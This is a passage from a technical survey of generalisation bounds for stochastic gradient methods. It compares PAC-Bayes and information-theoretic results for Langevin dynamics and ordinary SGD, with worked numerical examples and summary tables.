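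Negrea and colleagues build such a path from a random subset of $m$ training examples. For each mini-batch, the prior path uses the actual gradients of examples in the subset and substitutes the subset's average gradient for the others. The one-step divergence depends on the difference between the actual and substituted gradients, which they call the incoherence. In their experiments across several datasets and architectures, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm.

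Their best choice is $m=n-1$, which leaves out one example. The prior path then reproduces training exactly, except at steps whose mini-batch contains that example. With mini-batches of 100 from 50,000 images, this happens about 20 times in 10,000 steps. If the left-out example's gradient differs from the average by a vector of length 1, the mini-batch gradient is off by 0.01 each time. The total divergence is then about 0.001 nats. Their theorem for losses in $[0,1]$ gives a bound of about 0.02, a tenth of the bound from the data-free path.

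However, this bound holds in expectation. A PAC-Bayes bound can use only examples that the prior does not depend on, so the $n$ in its denominator becomes $n-m=1$. At 95% confidence, the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term alone would then push the bound above 1.

Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, also compare runs that differ in one example, but their prior is the average result of training on fresh datasets in which one example is blank and contributes no gradient, rather than the result of training on part of the sample. The data distribution determines this prior, so nobody can compute it, but the proof only requires that it exists. With full-batch gradients, each example has weight $1/n$ in the gradient, so the divergence is proportional to $1/n^2$ and its square root to $1/n$. In the running example, with a loss in $[0,1]$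 and individual gradients whose mean squared length is 1, their expected-value bound is 0.004.

For mini-batches, they require the step size to be at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma/(20M)$, where $M$ is an upper limit on the length of any gradient. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $M=1$ the limit is about 0.0007, so the running example's step size of 0.01 is about fourteen times too large. Mou and colleagues prove a similar expected-value bound with rate $1/n$ by comparing training on two datasets that differ in one example. Their bound has a similar restriction on step size. Each step with $\eta\beta M^2$ above $\ln 2$ adds $2/n$ to the bound, where $M$ now limits the difference between two examples' gradients. With $M=1$, all 10,000 steps of the running example exceed this threshold, and together they add 0.4 to the bound.

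Luo, Luo and Li (2022), *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, recover a high-probability guarantee by holding out many examples instead of one. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni in which the divergence is divided by the number of held-out examples, without a square root. In exchange, the bound multiplies the training error by a constant, 1.9 or 2.3 in their experiments.

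For Langevin training with full gradients, their prior path follows the average gradient over a random half of the data. The squared difference between the average over 25,000 examples and the average over all 50,000 is of order $1/m$. The divergence is therefore of order $T/n$, and its contribution to the bound is of order $T/n^2$. At $\delta=0.05$, their formula gives about 4 nats in the running example if every example's gradient has norm at most 1 throughout training. With mini-batches of size $b$, the contribution to the bound is of order $T/(bn)$.

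The tails of the gradients matter in these two theorems because the bounds contain the squared length of the longest gradient of any training example, rather than the mean square. The maximum appears because each bound must hold for one randomly drawn subset while growing only logarithmically in $1/\delta$. Markov's inequality would replace the maximum with the mean square but introduce a factor of $1/\delta$.

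Both are possible together because the posterior of Langevin training does not depend on the analyst's subset, so the PAC-Bayes proof can be averaged over all subsets before applying Markov's inequality. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged logarithm has the same upper bound as before, and the final bound contains the average divergence over subsets, which depends only on the mean square. For full gradients in the running example, this average is 0.1 nats, so the square-root bound is 0.013 with probability 95%, compared with 0.22 for the data-free path.

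The table gives the growth of each bound at a constant step size and noise level, with gradients of bounded size.

| Result | What the prior path uses | Order of the bound | Guarantee | Assumption on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | no data | $\sqrt{T/n}$ | high probability | sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$ |
| Negrea and colleagues | all examples but one | smaller of $\sqrt{T/(bn)}$ and $T/n$ | expected value | sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$ |
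| Li and colleagues | fresh data, one example blank | $\sqrt T/n$ | expected value | bounded |
| Luo and colleagues, full gradients | half the examples | $1/\sqrt n+T/n^2$ | high probability | between 0 and 1 |
| Luo and colleagues, mini-batches | half the examples | $1/\sqrt n+T/(bn)$ | high probability | between 0 and 1 |

For Luo and colleagues, the order refers to what the bound adds to the multiple of the training error.

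### A discrete prior for rounded gradients

The same paper applies a prior path to an algorithm without Gaussian noise. In floored gradient descent, each step follows the gradient over the subset and then adds a correction for the rest of the data, rounded towards zero to a multiple of a precision $\varepsilon$. The algorithm is deterministic, so a Gaussian prior would give an infinite divergence. Luo and colleagues instead let the prior path add a random vector of integers times $\varepsilon$, with large integers exponentially unlikely. The true correction is one of the possible values, so it has positive probability under the prior, and the one-step divergence is the logarithm of one over that probability. Summed over the run, it is at most

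$$3+\ln(dT)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2}{\varepsilon_t^2}\,\|\nabla\hat L(w_{t-1})-\nabla\hat L_J(w_{t-1})\|^2,$$

where $\hat L_J$ is the average training loss over the subset and $d$ the number of weights. The number of weights enters only through a logarithm, which is about 21 for their MNIST network with 1.4 million weights and 990 steps. With high probability over the data and the subset, the bound put that network's test error below 2.6%, and the measured error was 1.1%. On the CIFAR-10 colour images the bound was 19.8% and the measured error 18%.

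These numbers need care because rounding may remove most of the correction. In the MNIST run, the step size and the precision both start at 0.005, so rounding removes the correction to a weight unless the two gradients differ by at least 1. If few corrections remain, the algorithm is close to training on the subset alone, and the error on the other examples becomes a validation error, which is small for ordinary reasons. Luo and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that the error on those examples was close to the error on the full training set and well below the test error.

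### The best shape for the added noise

So far the added noise has had the same strength in every direction. If its covariance is instead a general matrix $\Sigma$, the average one-step divergence is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$, where $C$ is the average of $(g-g')(g-g')^\top$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, fix the total noise variance, which they find governs how much the noise harms the training loss, and look for the covariance that minimises an expected-value bound. The best covariance is proportional to the square root of the gradient covariance. For two directions with gradient variances 100 and 1, the best noise has variances in the ratio 10 to 1, and the divergence is 40% lower than with equal noise. In their experiments, the generalisation gap of SGLD was closer to that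 of ordinary SGD when the noise had this shape than when it was equal in every direction.

### Entropy flow

A path sum never decreases, because every step adds to it even if later noise has wiped out that step's effect on the weights. Entropy flow avoids this by tracking the divergence of the current weights through its time derivative.

The calculation is cleanest in continuous time, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$:

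$$dw_t=-\nabla\hat L(w_t)\,dt-\lambda w_t\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding a small Gaussian kick at every step. Without the training loss, this process would settle into the Gaussian $P=\mathcal N(0,\frac{1}{\lambda\beta}I)$. Mou and colleagues take $P$ both as the prior and as the distribution of the initial weights, so the divergence starts at zero. Let $q_t$ and $p$ be the densities of the current weights and the prior. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density of such a process evolves, gives

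$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)=-\frac1\beta\,I_t-\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\Big\langle\nabla\hat L,\nabla\ln\frac{q_t}{p}\Big\rangle,\qquad I_t=\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{q_t}{p}\Big\|^2.$$

The quantity $I_t$ is the relative Fisher information, which is large when the ratio of the densities changes steeply from place to place. The first term describes how noise and weight decay pull the distribution back towards the prior. The second describes how the training gradient pushes it away. This second term is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L\|^2+\frac{1}{2\beta}I_t$, so half of the pull towards the prior remains.

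A log-Sobolev inequality turns that remainder into forgetting. For the Gaussian prior it implies $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)\le I_t/(\lambda\beta)$, so a distribution that is far from the prior must also have a large Fisher information. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)\le-\frac\lambda2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)+\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L(w_t)\|^2,$$

and solving the inequality gives

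$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)\le\frac\beta2\int_0^t e^{-\frac\lambda2(t-u)}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L(w_u)\|^2\,du.$$

The effect of an early gradient decays exponentially, so if the gradients have mean squared length at most $G^2$, the divergence never exceeds $\beta G^2/\lambda$, however long training lasts. With $\beta=200$, $G=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is 2,000 nats. With steps of size 0.01, the path sum grows from 5,000 nats after 10,000 steps to 50,000 nats after 100,000 steps.

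With forgetting, each gradient initially contributes twice as much as it does in the path sum, so the path sum is better for short runs. Splitting the second term so that it uses up the whole pull towards the prior would restore the path sum's coefficient of $\beta/4$ but remove the forgetting.

Mou and colleagues extend the argument to SGLD with finite steps by constructing, for each step, a continuous process that ends in the same distribution. They obtain the same high-probability theorem as above, except that the discount factors $r_k$ now decay exponentially with the training time since step $k$. The theorem holds for any mini-batch gradient.

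A prior closer to the posterior would make the push smaller, but it must also satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality with a useful constant. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, describe this as the basic trade-off of the method. The resulting factor in the bound can be very large. Li and colleagues compare continuous-time training on two datasets that differ in one example, using one trained distribution in place of the Gaussian prior. Their expected-value bound has rate $1/n$ and stays finite as training continues, but it contains the factor $e^{4\beta C}$, where $C$ bounds the loss. At $\beta=200$ and $C=1$, this factor is about $10^{347}$.

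The classical method uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which ties it to Gaussian noise, although there is also a version for α-stable noise. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues extend the method to any training algorithm that applies the same rule at every step and whose next weights depend only on the current weights, the data and fresh randomness. They let the steps occur at the random times of a Poisson process, which gives a continuous-time process with an exact formula for the change in divergence. For sub-Gaussian losses, they obtain high-probability bounds with exponential forgetting. The guarantee averages over the random number of steps, which has a standard deviation of 100 when the expected number is 10,000.

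### A bound without gradients

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, get a ceiling on the divergence without log-Sobolev inequalities or gradient norms. They consider the same continuous-time process with weight decay, again started from the Gaussian $P$. If it runs forever, it settles into the Gibbs distribution, whose density is

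$$p_\infty(w)=\frac1Z\,p(w)\,e^{-\beta\hat L(w)},$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes it integrate to one. Applying the same random update to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, and the update leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged. So the divergence of the weights from the Gibbs distribution never rises, a fact that Harel and colleagues call a generalised second law of thermodynamics. Written out with the formula for $p_\infty$, it becomes

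$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\hat L+\ln Z\;\le\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\hat L+\ln Z.$$

The unknown constant cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)\;\le\;\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\hat L-\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\hat L\big).$$

The divergence is at most $\beta$ times the drop in training loss, so if the loss is nonnegative, the divergence never exceeds $\beta$ times the loss at initialisation. For an error between 0 and 1, this gives a high-probability bound of order $\sqrt{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P\hat L/n}$ that does not depend on the training time, the number of weights or the size of the gradients. These bounds hold even if the process never comes close to the Gibbs distribution.

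A ten-class network that starts with nearly uniform predictions has an initial cross-entropy of about $\ln 10\approx2.3$. At an inverse temperature of $\beta=200$, the divergence is then at most 460 nats and the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.07. At $\beta=50{,}000$, the number of training examples, the upper limit on the divergence rises to 115,000 nats and the bound is vacuous. To keep that limit within 5,000 nats, $\beta$ can be at most about 2,200.

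A model may not be able to train at such temperatures. For linear regression, Harel and colleagues found that the added noise does little harm when $\beta$ is much larger than the number of weights, and the bound is useful when $\beta$ is much smaller than the number of examples. An overparameterised network cannot meet both conditions. They still obtained non-vacuous, though not very tight, bounds for such networks on a few small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and of the SVHN house-number images.

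The bound on the average over runs requires only a finite mean training loss at initialisation. The single-draw bound replaces that mean with the largest training loss that any initial weights can produce, which is usually infinite for cross-entropy with Gaussian initial weights.

The proof also requires an explicit formula for the stationary distribution. The Gibbs formula is correct for full gradients in continuous time. Finite steps and mini-batches change the stationary distribution, usually to one with no known formula, so the bound does not directly apply to SGLD. Harel and colleagues suggest adding a rule that accepts or rejects each step to restore the Gibbs distribution.

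*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) tightens the result by accounting for how much the divergence from the Gibbs distribution has already fallen. Except in trivial cases, the divergence starts falling immediately, so the improved bounds are strictly smaller at every positive time. For long runs, they depend on the Gibbs distribution's average training error at higher temperatures.

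### Choosing when to stop

Entropy flow and the argument of Harel and colleagues describe the weights at a time fixed in advance. In practice developers often watch the training curves and keep whichever checkpoint looks best. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, cover this case with a high-probability bound on the largest gap anywhere along the path, averaged over runs. For bounded losses and SGLD its order is

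$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2}.$$

The bound on the largest gap along the path has the same form as the bound for the final weights from a data-free prior path without forgetting. The path sum already compares entire paths, so the change of measure applies to the largest gap just as it does to the final one. Under a data-free prior path, the weights at all $T$ steps are independent of the dataset, and a union bound over them adds $\ln T$ to the divergence. In the running example, this increases the divergence from 5,000 nats by 9.2 and raises the bound from 0.2238 to 0.2240. The bound still grows with the length of the run, and Harel and colleagues point out that any bound of this kind should, because a longer run has more chances to pass through weights with a large gap.

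## What replaces the added noise for ordinary SGD?

Ordinary SGD adds no noise, so from a fixed starting point it has only finitely many possible endpoints, and their distribution has infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. A discrete prior doesn't help, because the analyst has to choose its points before seeing the data. If the data vary continuously, almost surely none of the endpoints will be among them. On a real computer, rounding makes the divergence finite, but not small. A uniform prior over every setting of a million 32-bit weights allows a divergence of up to 22 million nats, which would put the running example's bound at about 15.

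Theorists have replaced the added noise with the random order of the examples, a random number of steps, the random initial weights, or noise that appears only in the proof.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a noisy copy of the training path:

$$\tilde w_{k+1}=\tilde w_k-\eta_k\,g_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_k^2I).$$

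The copy uses the gradient $g_k$ that SGD computes at the real weights $w_k$, so the noise accumulates without affecting later gradients. The copy ends at $w_T+\xi$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$ in every coordinate. Unlike SGLD's noise, this noise cannot harm training, because it is added only to the copy.

The step-by-step Gaussian comparison used for SGLD then bounds the gap of the noisy copy, and a penalty covers the difference between the copy's gap and the real one:

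$$\big|\mathbb E\,\text{gap}(w_T)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{n}\sum_k\frac{\eta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}\,\mathbb E[V_k+\Gamma_k]}\;+\;\big|\mathbb E[\text{gap}(w_T)-\text{gap}(w_T+\xi)]\big|.$$

Here $V_k$ is the mean squared distance between the mini-batch gradient and the population gradient $\nabla L(w_k)$, so it includes both the gradient noise and the difference between the training and population gradients. $\Gamma_k$ is the mean squared change in the population gradient when the accumulated noise shifts the weights.

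For 10,000 steps with $\eta=\sigma=0.01$, $V_k=1$, $\Gamma_k=0$, a loss in $[0,1]$ and 50,000 examples, the square-root term is 0.45. The accumulated virtual noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. To second order, the penalty is half that variance times the difference between the Hessian traces of the population and training losses. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace is the total curvature. Noise that raises both losses equally adds no penalty. More virtual noise shrinks the square-root term but usually raises the penalty.

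The theorem assumes that the loss is sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$. The proof uses this assumption once, to turn the mutual information between the noisy weights and the dataset into a bound on their gap. For the gradients, the theorem requires only that the average of $V_k+\Gamma_k$ is finite. To derive explicit rates for a single pass over the data, Neu and colleagues also assume that the gradient variance is uniformly bounded and that the gradients change smoothly. With one example per mini-batch, the bound does not vanish for the classical step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, while steps of order $1/n$ give a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. With about $\sqrt n$ steps, mini-batches of about $\sqrt n$ examples and step sizes of order $1/\sqrt n$, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$. All of these bounds hold in expectation.

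Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove $\Gamma_k$, which tends to grow during training because the virtual noise accumulates. They measure each mini-batch gradient against one fixed average gradient per step, which makes $V_k$ somewhat larger, and replace the sum by

$$\frac{s^2d}{n}\sum_k\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta_k^2\,\mathbb E V_k}{d\,\sigma_k^2}\Big)$$

under the square root. In the example this halves the first term to 0.22. An intermediate version of their theorem takes the logarithm before averaging over the noisy weights. It can therefore stay finite even when the mean of $V_k$ is infinite, as long as $V_k$ has a finite mean given the noisy weights and the logarithm of that mean is itself finite on average. This is a weaker condition on the gradients than the finite second moment that the SGLD bounds need.

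If the virtual noise does not lower the population loss on average, Wang and Mao can also choose the best noise level explicitly. The bound becomes

$$\frac32\Big(\frac{s^2T}{n}\sum_k\eta_k^2\,\mathbb E V_k\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\ell(w_T,z)\Big)^{1/3}.$$

In the example, it is 0.55 when the trace is 1, and it exceeds 1 once the trace passes about 6. The extra factor $T$ appears because noise accumulates over the run.

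### Attempts to make the virtual noise cheaper

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the accumulation of noise variance in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*. At each step they add fresh noise to the exact weights and discard the earlier noise, so the final perturbation has the variance of one step instead of $T$. They state one bound for sub-Gaussian losses with bounded average gradient variance and another, of order $n^{-2/3}$, for bounded losses with a bounded conditional mean of the gradient differences.

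Both bounds fail in a simple case. Let each example be $x=1$ or $x=-1$ with equal probability, and let the loss of a single weight $w$ be $-xw$, levelling off smoothly before it reaches 1 or −1. Full-batch gradient descent from zero takes the same step every time, $\eta$ times the average of the examples, so after $T$ steps the expected gap is $T\eta/n$. With virtual noise of standard deviation 0.1, the formula for bounded losses gives at most about $14\sqrt T\,\eta/n$. The penalty is negligible because the loss is linear near zero. After 10,000 steps of size 0.001 on 50,000 examples, the true gap is seven times the bound, and the sub-Gaussian formula gives an even smaller value. The proof is wrong because it adds each step's divergence to that of the previous noisy weights, but in this construction the next step doesn't start from the noisy weights.

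A sound way to add the noise only once was already in the work of Neu and colleagues. It replaces the path sum with the spread of the final weights around their mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,\|w_T-\mathbb E w_T\|^2}\;+\;\text{penalty}.$$

Because this term squares the total displacement, steps in the same direction add up without cancelling. The noise can also have a general covariance, so it can be larger in directions where the loss is flat and smaller where it is steep, but the covariance must be the same for every run.

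*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by letting the virtual perturbation depend on everything in the run, including the dataset and the final weights. Roughly, the proof shifts the weights towards a nearby point that depends less on the data, then adds Gaussian noise, and the bound includes a penalty for the resulting change in loss. In experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the measured generalisation gap fell as the batch size fell, but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The new bound followed the measured gap and was only slightly above it.

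This is the most encouraging numerical result for virtual noise, but the guarantee averages over datasets, so it does not certify a single trained network. The loss must also still be sub-Gaussian. Estimating the bound takes extra data and training because it depends on the curvature of the population loss and the covariance of the final weights over independent runs. Peng and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for gradient descent on convex problems with bounded gradients, including cases where earlier information-theoretic bounds do not shrink with $n$.

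*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) makes a less drastic change by letting the covariance of the virtual noise at each step depend on earlier weights, mini-batches and gradients, but not on current or future randomness. An analyst could then match the noise to the running gradient statistics that optimisers such as Adam keep. The bound holds in expectation and again requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian.

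Adapting the covariance can loosen the bound because the comparison process is not allowed to depend on the dataset. If that process cannot reproduce the adapted covariance, the bound includes the divergence between two Gaussians with different covariances, which can be large in high dimensions. For example, if the true variance is 10% above the reference variance in each of a million weights, the mismatch adds about 2,300 nats per step. The mismatch disappears when the comparison process can compute the same covariance from information it is allowed to use.

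### A high-probability version for one network

The virtual-noise theorems above average over datasets, but noise used only in the proof can also give a high-probability guarantee. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so an analyst can train with SGD, place a Gaussian around the final weights $w_T$ and apply the bound to that Gaussian. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts such a bound on the random weights into a bound on their mean by adding an exact penalty, the gap at the mean minus the average gap under the noise. Its theorem covers some unbounded losses, because the loss must be bounded for each fixed $w$ but the limit may vary with $w$.

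This route does not require tracking the training path. Suppose SGD trains a million weights and ends a distance of 10 from where it started, and the prior and posterior both have standard deviation 0.1. The divergence is $10^2/(2\times0.1^2)=5{,}000$ nats, as in the running example. If the Hessian traces of the training and population losses differ by 10, the penalty is about 0.05. The developer can compute the distance exactly, but the penalty depends on the unknown population loss, so certifying it requires a smoothness assumption. If the developer assumes only an upper limit $h$ on the curvature in any direction, the penalty could be as large as $\sigma^2dh=10{,}000\,h$.

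### A prior on the order of the examples

In *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, London (2017) puts the prior and posterior on the order in which SGD draws its examples instead of on the weights. Let $\theta=(i_1,\dots,i_T)$ be the sequence of drawn indices. SGD is deterministic given the dataset and $\theta$. The prior is uniform over all $n^T$ sequences, and the posterior is the developer's sampling rule. If that rule is uniform, the posterior equals the prior and the divergence is zero.

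The difficulty moves to another step of the proof. The standard argument fixes the weights before the data arrive, which makes the gap an average of independent terms. Fixing $\theta$ does not fix the weights, because they still depend on every example that SGD draws. London therefore needs algorithmic stability, a limit on how much the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one training example. If this limit is $\tau$ and the loss lies in $[0,1]$, replacing one example changes the gap by little, and the gap concentrates around its mean. London also assumes that changing one index in $\theta$ changes the loss by at most $\tau'$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the dataset, every posterior on sequences then satisfies

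$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{gap}]\le\tau+\sqrt{2\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)\Big(\frac{(1+2n\tau)^2}{n}+4T\tau'^2\Big)}.$$

London proves both stability conditions under demanding assumptions. Gradient lengths must be uniformly bounded by $M$, the objective's curvature must be at least $\mu>0$ in every direction, and step sizes must shrink roughly as $1/(\mu t)$. Neural network training does not satisfy the curvature assumption. With $M=1$, $\mu=1$, $T=n=50{,}000$, uniform sampling and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.08. Lowering $\mu$ to 0.1 raises it to 0.70.

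For non-convex objectives, London gives a bound that needs only a weaker form of stability in the data, but it grows with $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. With uniform sampling and stability $\tau=1/n$, the bound is about 0.07 at $\delta=0.05$ and about 17 at $\delta=10^{-6}$. The known stability results for this case also require step sizes that fall as $1/t$. A separate theorem turns the logarithmic bound into a single-draw guarantee, under both stability conditions and for sampling rules that draw each index independently.

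The divergence matters when the sampling rule adapts to the data. London tested a rule that draws examples more often when the model performs poorly on them. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the training loss faster than uniform sampling, and with the AdaGrad optimiser it gave a small but consistent gain in test accuracy early in training. But the bound allows such rules little departure from uniform sampling. If half of the examples receive two thirds of the draws throughout training, each draw adds only 0.057 nats to the divergence, but 50,000 draws add about 2,800, and even the favourable case with $\mu=1$ becomes vacuous. In London's experiment the sampling distribution moved away from uniform early on and returned towards it as the training loss settled.

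Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2023), in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, drop both the positive lower limit on curvature and the condition on changing an index. They let the stability $\tau_\theta$ depend on the order and assume that it has a sub-exponential tail under the prior. For all $\delta'\le1/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta'$ over the order,

$$\tau_\theta\le\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}[\tau_\theta]+c\ln(1/\delta').$$

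This tail condition concerns neither the loss on fresh data nor the size of the gradient noise. It concerns the random order, which the programmer controls, and Zhou and colleagues prove it for SGD. Compare two runs with the same order on datasets that differ in one example. When the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. A step on the differing example separates them by at most $2\eta M$. So

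$$\tau_\theta=2M^2\eta\times(\text{number of draws of the most frequently drawn example}).$$

In 50,000 uniform draws from 50,000 examples, each example is drawn once on average, and the most frequently drawn example usually appears seven or eight times. The probability of larger counts falls quickly, which gives the sub-exponential tail.

A moment bound for stable deterministic algorithms then handles the data for each fixed order. For losses in $[0,1]$, the resulting high-probability bound has order

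$$\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\max\Big\{\mathbb E_P[\tau_\theta]\,\ln^2 n,\;\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

For smooth convex losses with $T=n$ and steps of size $1/\sqrt T$, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, whereas London's bound does not shrink as $n$ grows at this level of stability. London's bound is better when the sampling rule is far from uniform, because it depends on the square root of the divergence rather than the divergence itself. The logarithms also make the new bound large in practice. If the unstated constant were 1, with $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for SGD would be about 3.3 at 50,000 examples and would fall below 1 only at about 1.6 million. Zhou and colleagues also cover convex losses that are not smooth, but the recommended number of steps is then of order $n^2$, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

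### A random number of steps

The Poisson-time method of Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues evaluates training after a random number of steps. If the expected number is $t$, the guarantee concerns the weighted average

$$e^{-t}\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{t^k}{k!}\,\mathbb E[\text{gap}(w_k)\mid S].$$

This averaging does not by itself make the divergence finite, because it turns finitely many possible endpoints into at most countably many, and a Gaussian prior still gives them probability zero. SGD from a fixed start still needs a source of continuous randomness.

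One of their theorems perturbs the final weights with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. It assumes a sub-Gaussian loss, gradients of length at most $M$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$. With high probability over the dataset, it bounds the average generalisation gap of the perturbed weights, using a divergence estimate that discounts early gradients exponentially. Extending the guarantee to the unperturbed weights adds the same kind of penalty as in Neu and colleagues' theorem.

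For this particular algorithm, a shorter argument gives a better estimate without random times. Starting from zero, SGD with weight decay has

$$\|w_T\|\le\eta\sum_{k<T}(1-\lambda\eta)^{T-1-k}\|g_k\|\le\frac M\lambda.$$

The divergence of the perturbed weights from the prior $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ is at most $\mathbb E\|w_T\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Bounding one factor of $\|w_T\|$ by the first inequality and the other by $M/\lambda$ gives the theorem's discounted sum with half the constant, for a fixed number of steps. With $M=1$ and $\lambda=\sigma=0.1$, the divergence never exceeds 5,000 nats. Poisson times are more useful for algorithms without such a direct bound. For example, Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues use them to obtain a bound for gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, with each gradient evaluated at randomly perturbed weights.

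Another theorem covers SGD without final noise, started from random weights. It assumes that the gradient of the log-ratio of the weights' density to the prior's grows at most linearly with distance from the origin. On a quadratic loss, full-batch gradient descent contracts the distribution of the weights by a constant factor at every step. The constants in the condition then grow exponentially with training time, so much of the original difficulty remains in the assumption.

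The average over steps can also be related to the actual training run if the distribution of the weights converges. If the loss is at most $B$ in absolute value and the distribution after $k$ steps is within $Ca^k$ of a limit in total variation, with $a<1$, the real and averaged gaps differ by at most $2BCe^{-(1-a)k}$. Total variation is a poor measure for SGD from a fixed start, because the weights after $k$ steps take only finitely many values, and the distance from such a distribution to a continuous limit is always 1. The theorem therefore includes a version that uses Wasserstein distance, for losses that are Lipschitz in the weights.

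### Randomness from the initial weights

Neural networks usually start from random Gaussian weights, so their final weights can have a density even when training itself is deterministic. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, use the initial distribution $p_0$ as the prior and follow its density through training. If the step size is at most half the reciprocal of the largest curvature, the update $w\mapsto w-\eta\nabla\hat L(w)$ is one-to-one in the region concerned. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-ratio of posterior to prior at the final weights:

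$$\ln\frac{p_0(w_0)}{p_0(w_T)}-\sum_{k<T}\ln\det\big(I-\eta_k\nabla^2\hat L(w_k)\big).$$

The first term compares the start and the end of the run under the initial distribution. The second term measures how much training compresses the distribution. A step with positive curvature pulls neighbouring runs together, which raises the density and therefore the bound. When $\eta$ times each curvature is small, a step adds about $\eta$ times the trace of the Hessian to the second term.

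The result is a single-draw bound that holds with high probability over the dataset and the initial weights, and the developer can in principle compute it from one run. It applies to any loss whose prior-averaged exponential moment is finite. Clerico and colleagues give versions for losses in $[0,1]$ and for sub-Gaussian losses. With a step size of 0.01 and a Hessian trace of 50, 10,000 steps add about 5,000 nats. If the first term is zero, the bound for a loss in $[0,1]$ is again about 0.22. Their published sub-Gaussian version fixes $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and gives about 22, but the general theorem allows any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, and a good choice reduces this to 0.45 for $s=1$.

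The method extends to SGD if each step uses the Hessian of its mini-batch loss. It needs no assumption about the tails of the gradient noise, but the curvature must stay within the step-size limit along the whole path with high probability. This condition can exclude ordinary training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks often drives the largest curvature up to about $2/\eta$, four times the limit here. The bound also keeps growing after the weights have stopped moving, by half a nat per step in the example, because neighbouring runs continue to converge on the same minimum. Clerico and colleagues leave tests of the bound's numerical tightness to future work.

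The table sets out what each route requires for ordinary SGD.

| Result | Source of randomness | Assumption on the loss | Assumption on training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neu and colleagues | virtual noise along the path | sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$ | finite average of $V_k+\Gamma_k$ | expected value |
| Peng and colleagues | virtual noise adapted to each run | sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$ | small curvature where the final weights vary most, for a small bound | expected value |
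| *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* | virtual noise around the final weights | bounded at each fixed $w$, with a limit that may vary | smoothness, to control the penalty | high probability, for the mean weights |
| London, logarithmic bound | order of the examples | bounded | bounded gradients, strongly convex objective | high probability, averaged over orders |
| Zhou and colleagues | order of the examples | bounded and convex | bounded gradients | high probability, averaged over orders |
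| Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues | Poisson time and final Gaussian noise | sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$ | bounded gradients, weight decay | high probability, averaged over steps and noise |
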